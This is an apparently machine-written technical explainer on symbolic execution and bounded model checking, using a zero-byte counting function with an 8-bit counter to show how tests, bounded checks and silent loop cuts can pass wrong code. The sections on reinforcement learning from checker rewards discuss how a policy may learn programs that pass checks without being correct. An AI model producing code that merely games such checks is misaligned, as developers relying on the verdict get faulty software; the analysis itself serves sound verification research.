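# Symbolic execution and bounded model checking as partial certificates for learned code

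## What it takes to check a program that a model wrote

Symbolic execution and bounded model checking are automatic methods for finding errors in a program, or for showing that a limited part of its behaviour contains none. Both treat the program's inputs as unknowns instead of running it on particular values. Symbolic execution works through the program one path at a time, while bounded model checking covers all runs up to some limit at once, such as every run that goes round each loop at most ten times. Both methods cover every input within the part they explore, which no list of tests does, but unlike a full proof, they leave the rest of the program's behaviour unchecked.

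Symbolic execution and bounded model checking are decades older than the language models whose output they now check. Learned code is program text written by a trained model, today usually a large language model. Models write it faster than people can read it, so much of the checking has to be automatic. Developers also use automatic checks in training, where a checker examines each program the model writes and the training procedure makes the programs that passed more likely. A pass from a bounded check is a partial certificate because it holds only for one property, under certain assumptions about the inputs, up to a certain bound, and for a particular model of the machine.

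### Properties and specifications

A checker can only compare a program with a statement of what the program should do. A property is such a statement, written precisely enough for a machine to check. Two examples are that the program never reads outside an array and that it always returns the same number as another program. The specification consists of the required properties and the assumptions about the program's inputs.

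In CBMC, a widely used bounded model checker for C, a programmer writes properties as assertions, conditions that must hold whenever a run reaches that line. The tool can also generate assertions for faults such as division by zero or arithmetic overflow. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, demonstrate the overflow check on a nine-line function for the absolute value of an integer. The function flips the sign of negative inputs and looks right. The check fails for the input −2,147,483,648, the only 32-bit integer whose positive counterpart does not fit into 32 bits. The same code would pass if the specification excluded this input.

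The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), in which research groups run their checkers on a shared set of problems every year, has had to define exactly what a checker must verify. Beyer and Strejček (2026) count 36,402 C tasks in the latest round in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The tasks cover only six properties, including memory safety, termination and the absence of overflow. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* defines overflow only for results of signed integer types. An unsigned counter that goes from 255 back to 0 does not violate the property, because C defines that behaviour.

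That gap matters for a very ordinary kind of function. The one here counts the zero bytes in an array `a` of length `n`:

```c
unsigned count8(const unsigned char *a, unsigned n) {
    unsigned char c = 0;              /* 8 bits: 0 to 255 */
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] == 0) c++;
    return c;
}
```

`count8` stays inside the array, terminates, and never overflows a signed value, but it still returns the wrong count. To catch the fault, someone has to specify the right count, and the easiest way is often to use a second program that people already trust. Here, `count_ref` is the same function with a wide counter, `unsigned c = 0;`, which cannot wrap because it has the same type as `n` and the array cannot hold more zeros than it has elements. The property to check is then `assert(count8(a, n) == count_ref(a, n));`. Checking whether two programs behave alike is called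 an equivalence check.

The 8-bit version, `count8`, returns the true count modulo 256, so it agrees with `count_ref` when the array has at most 255 zeros. With 256 zeros, `count_ref` returns 256 and `count8` returns 0. Only an array with at least 256 elements can reveal the difference.

### Tests, bounded checks and proofs

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it establishes only whether the program is correct for that input. Even when a program takes a single 32-bit argument, random tests can easily miss a bug. A million random tests of the absolute-value function would have about a 0.02 percent chance of hitting its one bad input.

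A bounded check covers all inputs up to a chosen size. In the counting example, a check limited to 16 bytes covers every possible array up to that length, including about 3.4 × 10^38 arrays of length 16 alone, and the program passes. This result is correct because none of those arrays holds 256 zeros. If the limit is raised to 256 bytes, the check fails and gives the array of 256 zeros as a counterexample.

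A proof for all runs needs an argument that does not depend on the array's length. For `count_ref`, the usual argument is that after every pass through the loop, `c` equals the number of zeros seen so far. This is true at the start and each pass preserves it, so it is true at the end, however long the array is. The same argument fails for `count8` because the pass that takes the counter from 255 to 0 makes the statement false. A person or a tool has to find a statement that every pass preserves, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. Bounded checks avoid that work, but they don't cover runs longer than the bound.

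### Solvers, verdicts and errors

Both methods rely on a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula over variables that can be true or false and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. For "(a or b) and not a" it returns a false, b true; for "a and not a" it returns that the formula is unsatisfiable. A checker represents each bit of the program's data as one such variable and builds a formula that is true exactly when some run violates the property. Values that satisfy the formula therefore give an input on which the program fails. An SMT solver accepts richer formulas, about integers, arrays or machine words, so the checker has less translating to do. In the absolute-value example of Kroening and colleagues, the formula had 221 variables, and the solver found the bad input in about four milliseconds. Such speed is not guaranteed, because SAT is NP-complete and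 no known method is fast on every formula. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*, contrasts this theoretical hardness with practice, where solvers have become a standard tool for many kinds of hard problems.

A checker's verdict is therefore pass, fail with a counterexample (a concrete input and run that violates the property), or unknown. SV-COMP counts crashes, timeouts and running out of memory as unknown, with generous limits of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. Tools differ in how they label a bounded check that found nothing. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the tutorial for another verifier, reserves TRUE for programs whose loops the tool has unrolled completely and prescribes UNKNOWN if longer runs remain. CBMC's developers speak of proving safety "under a given bound". Interpreting a pass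 therefore requires knowing which convention the tool follows and what the bound was.

A checker can misjudge whether a program does its intended task in two ways. It can pass a wrong program, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls an accepted error. The paper's example is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. The other mistake is a rejected correct program, which the checker does not pass, often because the solver ran out of time. An accepted error does not require a bug in the checker. A check of `count8` on arrays of up to 16 bytes gives a correct result for those arrays, but the program is still wrong for a user with a longer one. SV-COMP scores both mistakes, but only relative to the property as written. A wrong proof loses 32 points and a false alarm loses 16, while a correct proof earns 2 and an unknown scores 0, so a tool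 needs sixteen correct proofs to make up for one wrong one.

### Learning from the verdict

In reinforcement learning from an automatic check, the model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over the programs it might write for a given prompt. The policy writes several programs for the prompt, and the checker gives each one a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. An update to the model's parameters then raises the probability of the programs with higher rewards. An incorrect program that the checker accepts gets the same 1 as a correct program, and an unknown result gets the same 0 as a crash. Training therefore raises the probability of acceptance, which, as Moya and colleagues point out, does not depend on what share of the accepted programs is correct.

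The usual check for code is a set of tests. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend using compilation and test results as the main reward wherever the code can run. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, describe this as the dominant practice and list its drawbacks. Text that does not parse gets the same zero reward as a program that runs but fails every test, and a great many programs get zero early in training. Running the tests is also slow, and it nearly doubled the training time of two of their four models.

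Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, is a common way to turn rewards into updates. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares answers to the same prompt with each other. The policy generates a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two programs out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, each passing program scores about +1.73, and each failing one scores about −0.58. The update makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. Every token of a program receives the same score, so the score doesn't identify which line was at fault.

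If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the prompt contributes no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when rewards are 0 or 1 and *k* of *G* answers pass, the update is proportional to √(*k*(*G*−*k*))/*G*. This is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. If the policy solves a prompt with probability *p*, a group is unanimous with probability *p*^*G* + (1−*p*)^*G*, or about two times in three for a group of eight at a 5 percent success rate. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematical problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight are unanimous. One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to keep sampling prompts, discarding those whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full.

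Slow checkers further reduce the feedback that the policy gets. Checking a group of 64 programs for a single prompt could take 16 hours of processor time at SV-COMP's limit of 15 minutes per program. A training run needs a much shorter limit, so more verdicts come back unknown. If the checker times out on every program in the group, the policy gets no update from that group, even if all the programs were correct.

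### The counting example as a training task

Suppose a policy is prompted for a function that counts zero bytes, and it writes eight programs, four with an 8-bit counter and four with a wide one. The reward comes from tests on uniformly random arrays of length 256. Only the all-zero array exposes the fault in these tests, and a random draw produces it with probability (1/256)^256, or 2^−2048. In practice all eight programs pass and receive the same reward, so the update leaves the faulty version as likely as it was. If a ninth program joins the group and crashes, the rewards differ, and the update raises the probability of the 8-bit counters along with that of the correct ones.

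More tests of the same kind would not help, and there are too many arrays to try them all. An ordinary computer can run the absolute-value function on all of its roughly 4.3 billion inputs, but there are 2^2048 arrays of length 256, a number with 617 digits. A billion machines, each testing a billion arrays a second since the Big Bang, would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

Better-chosen tests do find this fault. A random array of 65,536 bytes contains 256 zeros on average, so about half of such arrays expose it, and a tester who suspects a narrow counter will try 256 zeros. But the tester has to suspect the fault first, and a training run covers thousands of prompts for which nobody has listed the possible faults. A bounded check needs no guess about the array's contents, but it does need a bound of at least 256. With a smaller bound, it passes all eight programs, just as the random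 tests did. It is still an open question whether a policy rewarded for passing checks up to a bound learns to write correct programs or programs that are correct only up to that bound.

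## How symbolic execution explores the paths of a program

The arrays [97, 98] and [5, 200] contain no zeros, so `count8` executes the same statements in the same order on both. A tester who tries both learns nothing from the second. Symbolic execution avoids such repeats by running the program on symbols that stand for arbitrary values, and it separates inputs only where the program's branches send them down different paths. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) described it as a practical approach between testing and program proving, which was then far from routine use. King's group at IBM had built EFFIGY, a system that symbolically executed small programs with integer variables.

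### The algorithm

The tool first gives each input a symbol in place of a value. For an array of two bytes, let the symbols be α₀ and α₁. The tool then keeps a separate state for each path it is following. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) represents a state as the next statement, a symbolic store σ and a formula π. The store maps each variable to an expression over the symbols. The formula, called the path condition, describes exactly the inputs that make the program follow this path. It starts as "true" because every input reaches the first statement.

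An assignment changes only the store. If `x` holds α₀, then after `y = 2*x + 1` the variable `y` holds 2α₀ + 1. At a branch, the tool evaluates the condition in the store, which gives a formula q over the symbols. It then uses the solver to check whether the path condition π can be true together with q, and whether it can be true together with not-q. If only one side has a solution, every input on this path goes the same way and the tool drops the other side. If both have solutions, the tool copies the state, adds q to one path condition and not-q to the other, and follows both. King calls this a forking execution.

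An assertion works like a branch with an error on its false side. The tool queries the solver for values that satisfy π and violate the assertion, and any solution is a counterexample. At the end of a path the tool solves π once more, which yields a concrete test input for that path. In pseudocode, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

```
states = { (first statement, every input a fresh symbol, true) }
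while states is not empty:
    remove some (s, σ, π) from states
    if s is "x = e":
        add (next statement, σ with x ↦ value of e in σ, π)
    if s is "if (e) A else B":
        q = value of e in σ
        if π ∧ q  has a solution:  add (A, σ, π ∧ q)
        if π ∧ ¬q has a solution:  add (B, σ, π ∧ ¬q)
    if s is "assert(e)":
        q = value of e in σ
        if π ∧ ¬q has a solution:  report it as a counterexample
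        if π ∧ q  has a solution:  add (next statement, σ, π ∧ q)
    if s is the end of the program:
        save a solution of π as a test input
```

A loop needs no rule of its own, because it is a branch that the program reaches again and again.

King concludes from these rules that at least one real input follows each completed path, because the tool drops any state whose path condition has no solution. He also concludes that no input follows two paths, because any two paths split at a fork where q holds on one and not-q holds on the other. The path conditions therefore divide the inputs into classes that do not overlap. King also points out that running the program on symbols and then substituting numbers gives the same result as running it on those numbers, so whatever the tool establishes for a path holds for every input in its class.

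Most of the running time goes into the solver. KLEE, a tool for C programs that Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented in *KLEE* in 2008, spent 92 percent of its time there when unoptimised. Leaving out constraints irrelevant to the query and reusing earlier answers together cut the average number of queries for the same work from 13,717 to 699 and the time from 300 seconds to 20. One of the two queries at each branch can also be avoided, because the path condition already has a known solution. That solution satisfies either q or not-q, so only the other side needs checking. The *Changelog* of CrossHair, a tool for Python, reports that this reduced solver calls per branch from about two to about one.

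The pseudocode does not handle the case where the solver cannot decide whether a branch is feasible, which King already foresaw. A tool that keeps such a branch may follow a path that no input takes and raise a false alarm, while a tool that drops it may miss an error further along that path.

### Four paths for an array of two bytes

Take the check `assert(count8(a, 2) == count_ref(a, 2))` with both bytes symbolic. The loop test `i < n` compares two ordinary numbers, 0 and 2, so it does not fork. The test `a[0] == 0` becomes the formula α₀ = 0. Nothing is known about α₀ yet, both sides have solutions, and the state forks. On the second pass each of the two states forks again on α₁ = 0. When `count8` returns, there are four states:

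| Path condition | `count8` returns | Arrays in the class | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀ = 0 ∧ α₁ = 0 | 2 | 1 | [0, 0] |
| α₀ = 0 ∧ α₁ ≠ 0 | 1 | 255 | [0, 1] |
| α₀ ≠ 0 ∧ α₁ = 0 | 1 | 255 | [1, 0] |
| α₀ ≠ 0 ∧ α₁ ≠ 0 | 0 | 65,025 | [1, 1] |

Next `count_ref` runs on the same bytes. It tests α₀ = 0 again, but every path condition already determines whether α₀ = 0, so the solver rules out one side and execution does not fork. (King illustrates the same effect with two loops that run to the same limit, where only the first one forks.) The assertion then compares two plain numbers on each path, such as 2 with 2, and holds on all four. Together the four classes contain all 65,536 arrays of two bytes.

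The counter `c` never becomes symbolic here, because each path fixes how many zeros the array has. With 256 bytes, the fault lies only on the path where every byte is zero. The number of paths doubles with every byte, so there are 2^256 paths, and whether the tool ever reaches the faulty one depends on the search order. A depth-first search finds the error on its first path if it always takes the "zero" side first, and on its last path if it always takes the other side first.

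### Concolic testing

Some code does not translate into formulas that a solver can handle, such as a library function without source code, or arithmetic too hard for the solver. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) can still explore programs that contain such code. It runs the program on random concrete values while recording the symbolic condition of each branch the run takes. It then negates the last condition that it has not yet tried both ways, solves the resulting formula for a new input, and runs the program again. *CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005) extended the method to inputs that contain pointers and named it concolic, from "concrete" and "symbolic".

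In the counting example, suppose the first random array is [17, 203]. The run records α₀ ≠ 0 and α₁ ≠ 0. Negating the second condition gives α₀ ≠ 0 ∧ α₁ = 0, with the solution [17, 0]. The tool has now explored both sides of the second branch for a non-zero first byte, so it goes back and negates the first condition. It keeps old values where the formula leaves them free, which gives [0, 0]. Negating the second condition of that run gives an array such as [0, 1], so four runs cover the four paths.

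Random testing does much worse than directed search when only a few input values trigger a failure. Godefroid and colleagues tried DART on a small air-conditioning controller that fails only if the first message is 3 and the second is 0. Two random 32-bit messages have a 1 in 2^64 chance of being that pair, while the directed search found the failure in seven runs and less than a second. On oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony, DART crashed 65 percent of about 600 functions, but that figure depends on the input assumptions. DART passes a null pointer for a pointer argument half the time, and a function may crash on one even if no real caller would pass it.

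When the solver can't handle an expression, DART uses its value from the concrete run instead. One example in the paper begins with `if (x*x*x > 0)`, which DART's solver can't handle because it supports only linear arithmetic. A purely symbolic tool can get stuck at that line. DART follows the branch that the concrete value of `x` takes and finds a later error that depends on a simple test of `y`.

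However, the branch on the cube leaves no condition to negate, so the tool cannot compute an input that takes the other side and has to rely on another random draw to reach it. The same can happen in the counting example if a model writes the function with `memchr`, the C library routine that finds a byte in an array. DART runs library routines as black boxes. Given an array without zeros, it would record only that `memchr` returned a null pointer. It would have no formula linking that result to the bytes, so it could not compute an array that contains a zero.

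Replacing a symbol with the value 17 means assuming that the symbol equals 17. If the tool adds this assumption to the path condition, it stays accurate but covers only some of the path's inputs. If it leaves the assumption out, the path condition becomes wrong. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of an external function that replaces `x` with its absolute value, a change the tool does not track. The tool computes x = −1 to reach an error that requires a negative `x`, but the actual run takes the other branch, and the tool cannot detect that no input reaches the error. They call this mismatch between the expected and actual path a path divergence, and cite rates of over 60 percent for SAGE, Microsoft's concolic tool.

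### Memory, files, library calls and floating-point numbers

In the trace above, `a[i]` always referred to a definite element because `i` was an ordinary number. If the index is symbolic, the tool cannot determine which element the program reads. King considered forking once for each possible element, or storing a conditional value of the form "if i = 1 then x, else if i = 3 then y", but found neither very satisfactory. KLEE represents every object in memory as a separate array in the solver, since the solver could almost never handle a single flat memory. When a pointer may refer to several objects, KLEE copies the state once for each object. Cadar and colleagues accept this copying because in most programs they tested a symbolic pointer refers to only one object.

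Pointers in the input raise a different difficulty, because the tool has to create the data they point to. In one example from the CUTE paper, triggering an error requires a list cell that holds a particular number and whose `next` field points back to the cell itself. Over four runs, CUTE starts with a null pointer, allocates a cell when a branch requires one, adjusts the number, and makes the cell point to itself. It keeps its pointer formulas simple by allowing only statements that two pointers are equal or unequal or that one is null. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, but it was good enough to find two previously unknown errors in SGLIB, a C library of data structures, which the developers then fixed.

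Files need a model because a program may write to a file on one path and not on another, and later reads on each path must reflect the difference. The survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) states that every path must keep a consistent view of its environment. KLEE redirects about 40 system calls to replacements written in about 2,500 lines of C. Its symbolic file system has one directory, and the user sets the fixed number of files and their sizes. When a program opens a file whose name is symbolic, KLEE creates one path for each of these files and one on which the call fails. KLEE can also make other system calls fail on purpose. This raised line coverage for `pwd`, the Unix command that prints the current directory, from 21 to 73 percent.

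For ordinary library functions, KLEE compiles the source of a small C library together with the program and executes both symbolically, so it would follow the loop inside `memchr` and fork on each byte. Without source code, either someone has to write a stand-in for the function, which takes considerable effort, or the tool has to call the real function on concrete values, which may miss some of the program's behaviour (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025, *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*). A stand-in also becomes part of the certificate. If it never returns an error code that the real function can return, the tool never visits the code that handles that error.

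Floating-point numbers are hard to model because they round. The statement x + 1 > x is true of every real number, but it is false for a 64-bit floating-point variable that holds 9,007,199,254,740,992, because adding 1 leaves the value unchanged. A tool that models such variables as real numbers would therefore pass an assertion that fails on the machine. CrossHair models floating-point inputs as reals, so it does not give its strongest verdict when one is involved. Newer versions also model some of these values using the rules that processors follow.

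### What finished and unfinished explorations prove

If the set of states becomes empty, the tool has followed every path an input can take, and each assertion holds on all of them. King states that for a program with a finite tree of paths and an explicit specification, exhaustive symbolic execution and a proof of correctness "are exactly the same process". The paper's main example is a binary search for a number in a sorted array. For an array of five elements, it has eleven paths, one for each position where the number may be and one for each of the six gaps where it would fall if it were missing. If the array's length is also a symbol, the tree is infinite, and symbolic execution alone cannot prove the search correct for every length.

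Even a complete exploration's result holds only for the machine model it uses. King's idealised version uses integers of unlimited size, so the counter in `count8` would go from 255 to 256, and an exploration of all arrays of length 256 would miss the fault. The binary search has a similar fault because it computes the midpoint as (L+U)/2, and on a real machine L + U can overflow the largest integer. KLEE models each instruction of the compiled program with bit-level accuracy, so it would detect both faults if it reached the paths where they occur.

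Godefroid and colleagues prove a theorem with the same content for concolic testing. If DART reports a bug, some input really triggers it. If DART stops without reporting a bug, no input leads to an error and the runs have covered every path. In all other cases, it runs forever. The second guarantee depends on two flags that DART switches off as soon as it replaces a product of inputs, or a pointer that depends on an input, with a concrete value. Once either flag is off, DART never stops without reporting a bug. The theorem is about a simplified machine language without library calls, so it does not cover a program that relies on `memchr`.

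The word "sound" has two meanings in these papers. Baldoni and colleagues call an analysis sound if it misses no unsafe input, while Godefroid and colleagues call a reported error sound if it is real.

An unfinished exploration proves the property only for the inputs on the paths that the tool completed. Most explorations in KLEE's best-known experiment were unfinished. Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in GNU COREUTILS, the basic commands of Unix-like systems such as `ls` and `sort`, and only some of the runs finished early. The generated tests executed 84.5 percent of all lines, against 67.7 percent for the tests that the developers had built up over fifteen years. KLEE's average per program was 90.9 percent. KLEE's figures include extra runs in which it made system calls fail. Without those runs, it covered 79.9 percent of all lines with only 3,321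 tests, about 37 per program.

KLEE also found ten fatal errors in COREUTILS, three of which had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years. One was in `pr`, which lays out files for printing. The code assumed that the remainder of a division can't be negative, but backspaces in the input can push a position below zero, and the program then writes past the end of a buffer. In the 452 programs that Cadar and colleagues checked, which included two other collections of Unix tools and an operating system kernel, KLEE found 56 serious bugs. KLEE outputs an input that triggers each error, so the developers could rerun the failures on the unmodified programs, and they confirmed and fixed the COREUTILS errors within two days.

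These results are strong evidence that the method finds bugs, but high coverage does not show that a program is correct. The array [0, 1] alone executes every line of `count8` and both sides of every branch, so tests can reach full coverage without trying an array of 256 zeros. The standard runs also gave each program two symbolic files of eight bytes, so a command that counted the zero bytes in its input with an 8-bit counter could never have received 256 of them. And KLEE by itself checks only for crashes and violated assertions, as Cadar and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the developers' tests usually compare the output with the right answer. To check outputs as well, they compared 67 of the COREUTILS programs with their counterparts in BUSYBOX, a collection for small devices, using the same kind of equivalence check as the one between `count8` and `count_ref`. They found wrong results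 and many inconsistencies.

### Tools in use now

Symbolic execution has been part of routine testing at Microsoft since 2008. According to Baldoni and colleagues, it accounted for nearly 30 percent of the bugs that the company found by feeding altered files to its programs during the development of Windows 7. KLEE is still available as open-source software. Among other tools, angr handles compiled programs without source code, Symbolic PathFinder handles Java, Mythril checks contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and Owi covers C, C++, Rust and WebAssembly.

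Li and colleagues built AutoExe, a tool that replaces the solver with a language model. It splits a program into paths, gives each one to the model as ordinary code, and prompts the model to judge whether the property holds on that path. This method can handle unbounded loops and missing library source, and smaller models are more accurate with it than when prompted about the whole program. But the answer is the model's estimate, so a pass is not a certificate even for the paths that AutoExe examined.

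CrossHair is a symbolic execution tool for Python, a language in which language models write a great deal of code. A programmer annotates a function with types and with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. CrossHair's *How Does It Work?* explains that the tool calls the function with stand-in objects instead of analysing the program text. These objects behave like integers or strings but hold formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. When Python reaches an `if` and needs a definite true or false, the stand-in queries Z3. If both answers are possible, CrossHair picks one at random, adds the choice to the path condition, and makes a different choice on a later call. Each call therefore follows one path from the beginning, whereas KLEE copies the state at the fork. Developers can also use CrossHair as an engine inside Hypothesis, a popular Python testing tool that otherwise generates inputs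 at random.

CrossHair reports "Confirmed over all paths" when it has no paths left to explore. Its developer accepts this as verification, assuming the function is deterministic, runs in a single thread and always terminates. CrossHair does not check termination, so it may confirm a property of a function that loops forever on some inputs. The stand-ins also have to match real Python objects exactly. Until version 0.0.111, a fault in the stand-in for one type of array led CrossHair to confirm conditions that had counterexamples.

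More often, CrossHair times out and reports the result as unknown, because most operations on lists or strings of arbitrary length create infinitely many paths. This happens with a Python version of the counting function that accepts arrays of any length. Requiring the array to have exactly two elements makes the number of paths finite, but CrossHair then never tries an array of 256 zeros.

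## How bounded model checking turns a program into one formula

On an array of 256 bytes, `count8` has 2^256 paths, far more than any tool can follow one by one. Bounded model checking instead copies the loop body a fixed number of times, translates the copies into one logical formula that covers every path through them, and runs a solver on that formula.

### The original form for transition systems

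*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, introduced bounded model checking in 1999. At the time, model checkers for circuits stored the set of reachable states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent Boolean functions compactly. BDDs could handle hundreds of state bits, but for larger circuits they often needed more memory than the computer had. Biere and colleagues replaced them with a formula for a SAT solver.

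A state s of the system is a list of bits. I(s) is true if the system can start in s, T(s, s′) is true if one step can lead from s to s′, and P(s) is true if s satisfies the property. To check runs of up to k steps, the tool makes k + 1 copies of the state bits, s₀ to sₖ, and builds this formula:

```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)
      ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))
```

The first line holds for exactly those sequences of states that are real runs, and the second holds if the property fails in at least one of those states. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values for s₀ to sₖ are a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, no run violates the property within its first k steps, but a violation may still occur at step k + 1. Biere and colleagues prove that the property holds on all runs exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable for every k. A tool can start at k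 = 0 and raise k by one each time, so that the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one.

The counting example fits this form if the state consists of an 8-bit counter c and a 32-bit counter r. Both start at 0. In each step the program reads one byte and either leaves both counters unchanged or raises both by one, with c returning to 0 after 255. The property is c = r. For every k up to 255 the formula is unsatisfiable. At k = 256 it has one solution, in which every step raises both counters and the run ends with c = 0 and r = 256.

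Some properties require that something eventually happens, and no finite run can violate such a property by itself. One example in the paper is a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts, but a design error feeds in a 1 each time instead of a 0. Three non-empty states in a row don't show a violation, because the register might become empty at the next step. The formula therefore also requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one, which closes the run into an endless loop. The solver finds such a loop in which all three bits are always 1.

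Biere and colleagues tested the method on circuits known to be hard for BDDs, so their comparison favours SAT. For a 16-bit multiplier, one BDD-based checker ran for more than 17 hours on the eighth output bit without finishing, and a better one exceeded a gigabyte on the ninth bit. The faster of their two SAT solvers checked all sixteen bits in about 18 minutes, using at most five megabytes of memory.

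### From program text to equations

A program is also a transition system if the state includes the line that runs next, but the formula would then need a description of the whole program for every statement executed. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, explain that CBMC instead works on the program text and unrolls loops rather than steps. Their own tool, Kani, translates Rust programs into CBMC's internal format, which CBMC then checks. ESBMC grew out of the same code base as CBMC, according to Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, a survey co-written by the tool's lead developer. ESBMC now also accepts C++, Python and several other languages.

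The first step is to remove the loops. The tool replaces each loop with nested `if` statements, one for each allowed iteration. With two copies of the body, the loop of `count8` becomes:

```c
unsigned char c = 0;
unsigned i = 0;
if (i < n) {                      /* first copy */
    if (a[i] == 0) c++;
    i++;
    if (i < n) {                  /* second copy */
        if (a[i] == 0) c++;
        i++;
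        assert(!(i < n));         /* unwinding assertion */
    }
}
```

The `if` statements let a run leave early, so the unrolled code behaves like the original for arrays of zero, one or two bytes. The last line is the unwinding assertion, which fails if the loop would have continued. The tool removes function calls in a similar way, replacing each call with the body of the called function, as it does for both functions in the check `assert(count8(a, n) == count_ref(a, n))`. A recursive function would produce endless copies, so the bound applies to recursion as well.

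Next the tool renames the variables so that the program assigns each one only once. An equation such as c = c + 1 has no solution, but c₁ = c₀ + 1 has many. Programmers call the result static single assignment form. Where two branches meet again, a conditional expression selects the right value. The variable `i` holds only the known values 0, 1 and 2, so the tool can substitute them. With aⱼ for the byte `a[j]`, c for the counter in `count8` and r for the one in `count_ref`, this leaves:

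```
c₀ = 0
c₁ = if (0 < n and a₀ = 0) then c₀ + 1 else c₀
c₂ = if (1 < n and a₁ = 0) then c₁ + 1 else c₁

r₀ = 0
r₁ = if (0 < n and a₀ = 0) then r₀ + 1 else r₀
r₂ = if (1 < n and a₁ = 0) then r₁ + 1 else r₁
```

The six lines differ only in the width of the numbers. Each c is a vector of 8 bits and each r is a vector of 32. The tool translates the arithmetic into Boolean logic for a SAT solver. The lowest bit of c + 1 is the opposite of the lowest bit of c, and each higher bit flips exactly when all the lower bits of c are 1. There is no ninth bit to receive the last carry, so 255 + 1 gives 0, as it does on the machine.

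Finally, the tool adds the negated properties. Delmas and colleagues write the general formula as all the equations together with "at least one assertion fails", where the assertions include the user's own, the automatic safety checks and the unwinding assertions. In the example, leaving out the safety checks, that is:

```
(the six equations) ∧ (c₂ ≠ r₂ ∨ n > 2)
```

The counters cannot differ, because neither can exceed 2. But n can be 3, so the solver returns a solution that violates the unwinding assertion. If the specification includes the assumption n ≤ 2, no solution remains and the check passes for all arrays of up to two bytes.

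To report a counterexample, the tool looks up the solver's value for each renamed variable and prints them in the order of the program's assignments. For `count8` on 256 zeros, the printed counter would climb from 0 to 255 and then drop to 0, so a programmer could see what went wrong.

CBMC mainly breaks everything down into single bits for a SAT solver. ESBMC keeps operations such as addition and array access whole and sends them to an SMT solver. Dantas and colleagues say this makes the formulas smaller and easier to solve. Both encodings preserve the formula's meaning as long as integers keep their machine width.

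### What happens at the bound

The check of `count8` with two copies of the body has to do something with an array of three bytes. With an unwinding assertion, the tool reports that longer runs exist. A silent cut replaces the assertion with an assumption that the loop has ended. The formula then becomes:

```
(the six equations) ∧ n ≤ 2 ∧ c₂ ≠ r₂
```

The formula has no solution, so the tool reports a pass. But the tool has imposed a limit on the array's length that nobody specified, and its verdict includes no warning about it.

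CBMC's training page *Loop unwinding* shows the effect of unwinding assertions on a program that fills an array of unknown length with zeros and then asserts that every element is zero. With a limit on the loops and no unwinding assertions, CBMC prints "SUCCESS". Turning on unwinding assertions makes it print a failure, because the array may be longer than the limit allows.

A silent cut also removes everything that a long run would do after the loop. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* has an example in which a loop runs 10,000 times before `assert(0)`, an assertion that fails whenever a run reaches it. If the tool silently cuts the loop at a small limit, no run reaches the assertion and the tool finds no violation. In the counting example, the comparison of the two results also comes after the loops. If the array has exactly three bytes and the tool cuts the loops after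 two iterations, no run reaches the comparison.

CBMC offers a third treatment with the option `--partial-loops`, which lets a run leave the loop at the bound even though the loop condition still holds. CBMC then checks the code after the loop, but in states that may never occur. For example, an assertion after the loop that `i` equals `n` always holds in the real program, but with three bytes and two copies of the body it would fail, because `i` is 2 at that point.

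The present defaults favour the unwinding assertion, with some exceptions:

- **CBMC** has inserted unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, according to the manual page of Kroening and colleagues. The CProver manual still describes them as optional, which was correct for older versions. A pass from an older version, or from a script that uses `--no-unwinding-assertions`, may rest on a silent cut. If the user sets no limit, CBMC unrolls each loop until it can simplify the loop condition to false, which for an array of unknown length may exhaust the computer first.
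- **ESBMC** inserts them in its ordinary mode. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms* describes two other modes that use silent cuts while they raise the bound step by step, up to 50 by default. The mode `--falsification` only searches for errors and cannot show that a program is correct. The mode `--incremental-bmc` adds a separate check that every loop has been fully unrolled before it reports success.
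- **Kani** also uses unwinding assertions, and may never finish if the user sets no limit. In Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, a limit that is deliberately too low makes one check out of 67 fail, namely the unwinding assertion. Kani marks the other 66 as undetermined.

Kani ends this output with "FAILED", the same word it uses for a real bug, even though an unwinding failure does not mean that the program is wrong. A training script that looked only at that word would give a correct program no reward if the bound was too small. With silent cuts, the script would make the opposite mistake and give `count8` the full reward.

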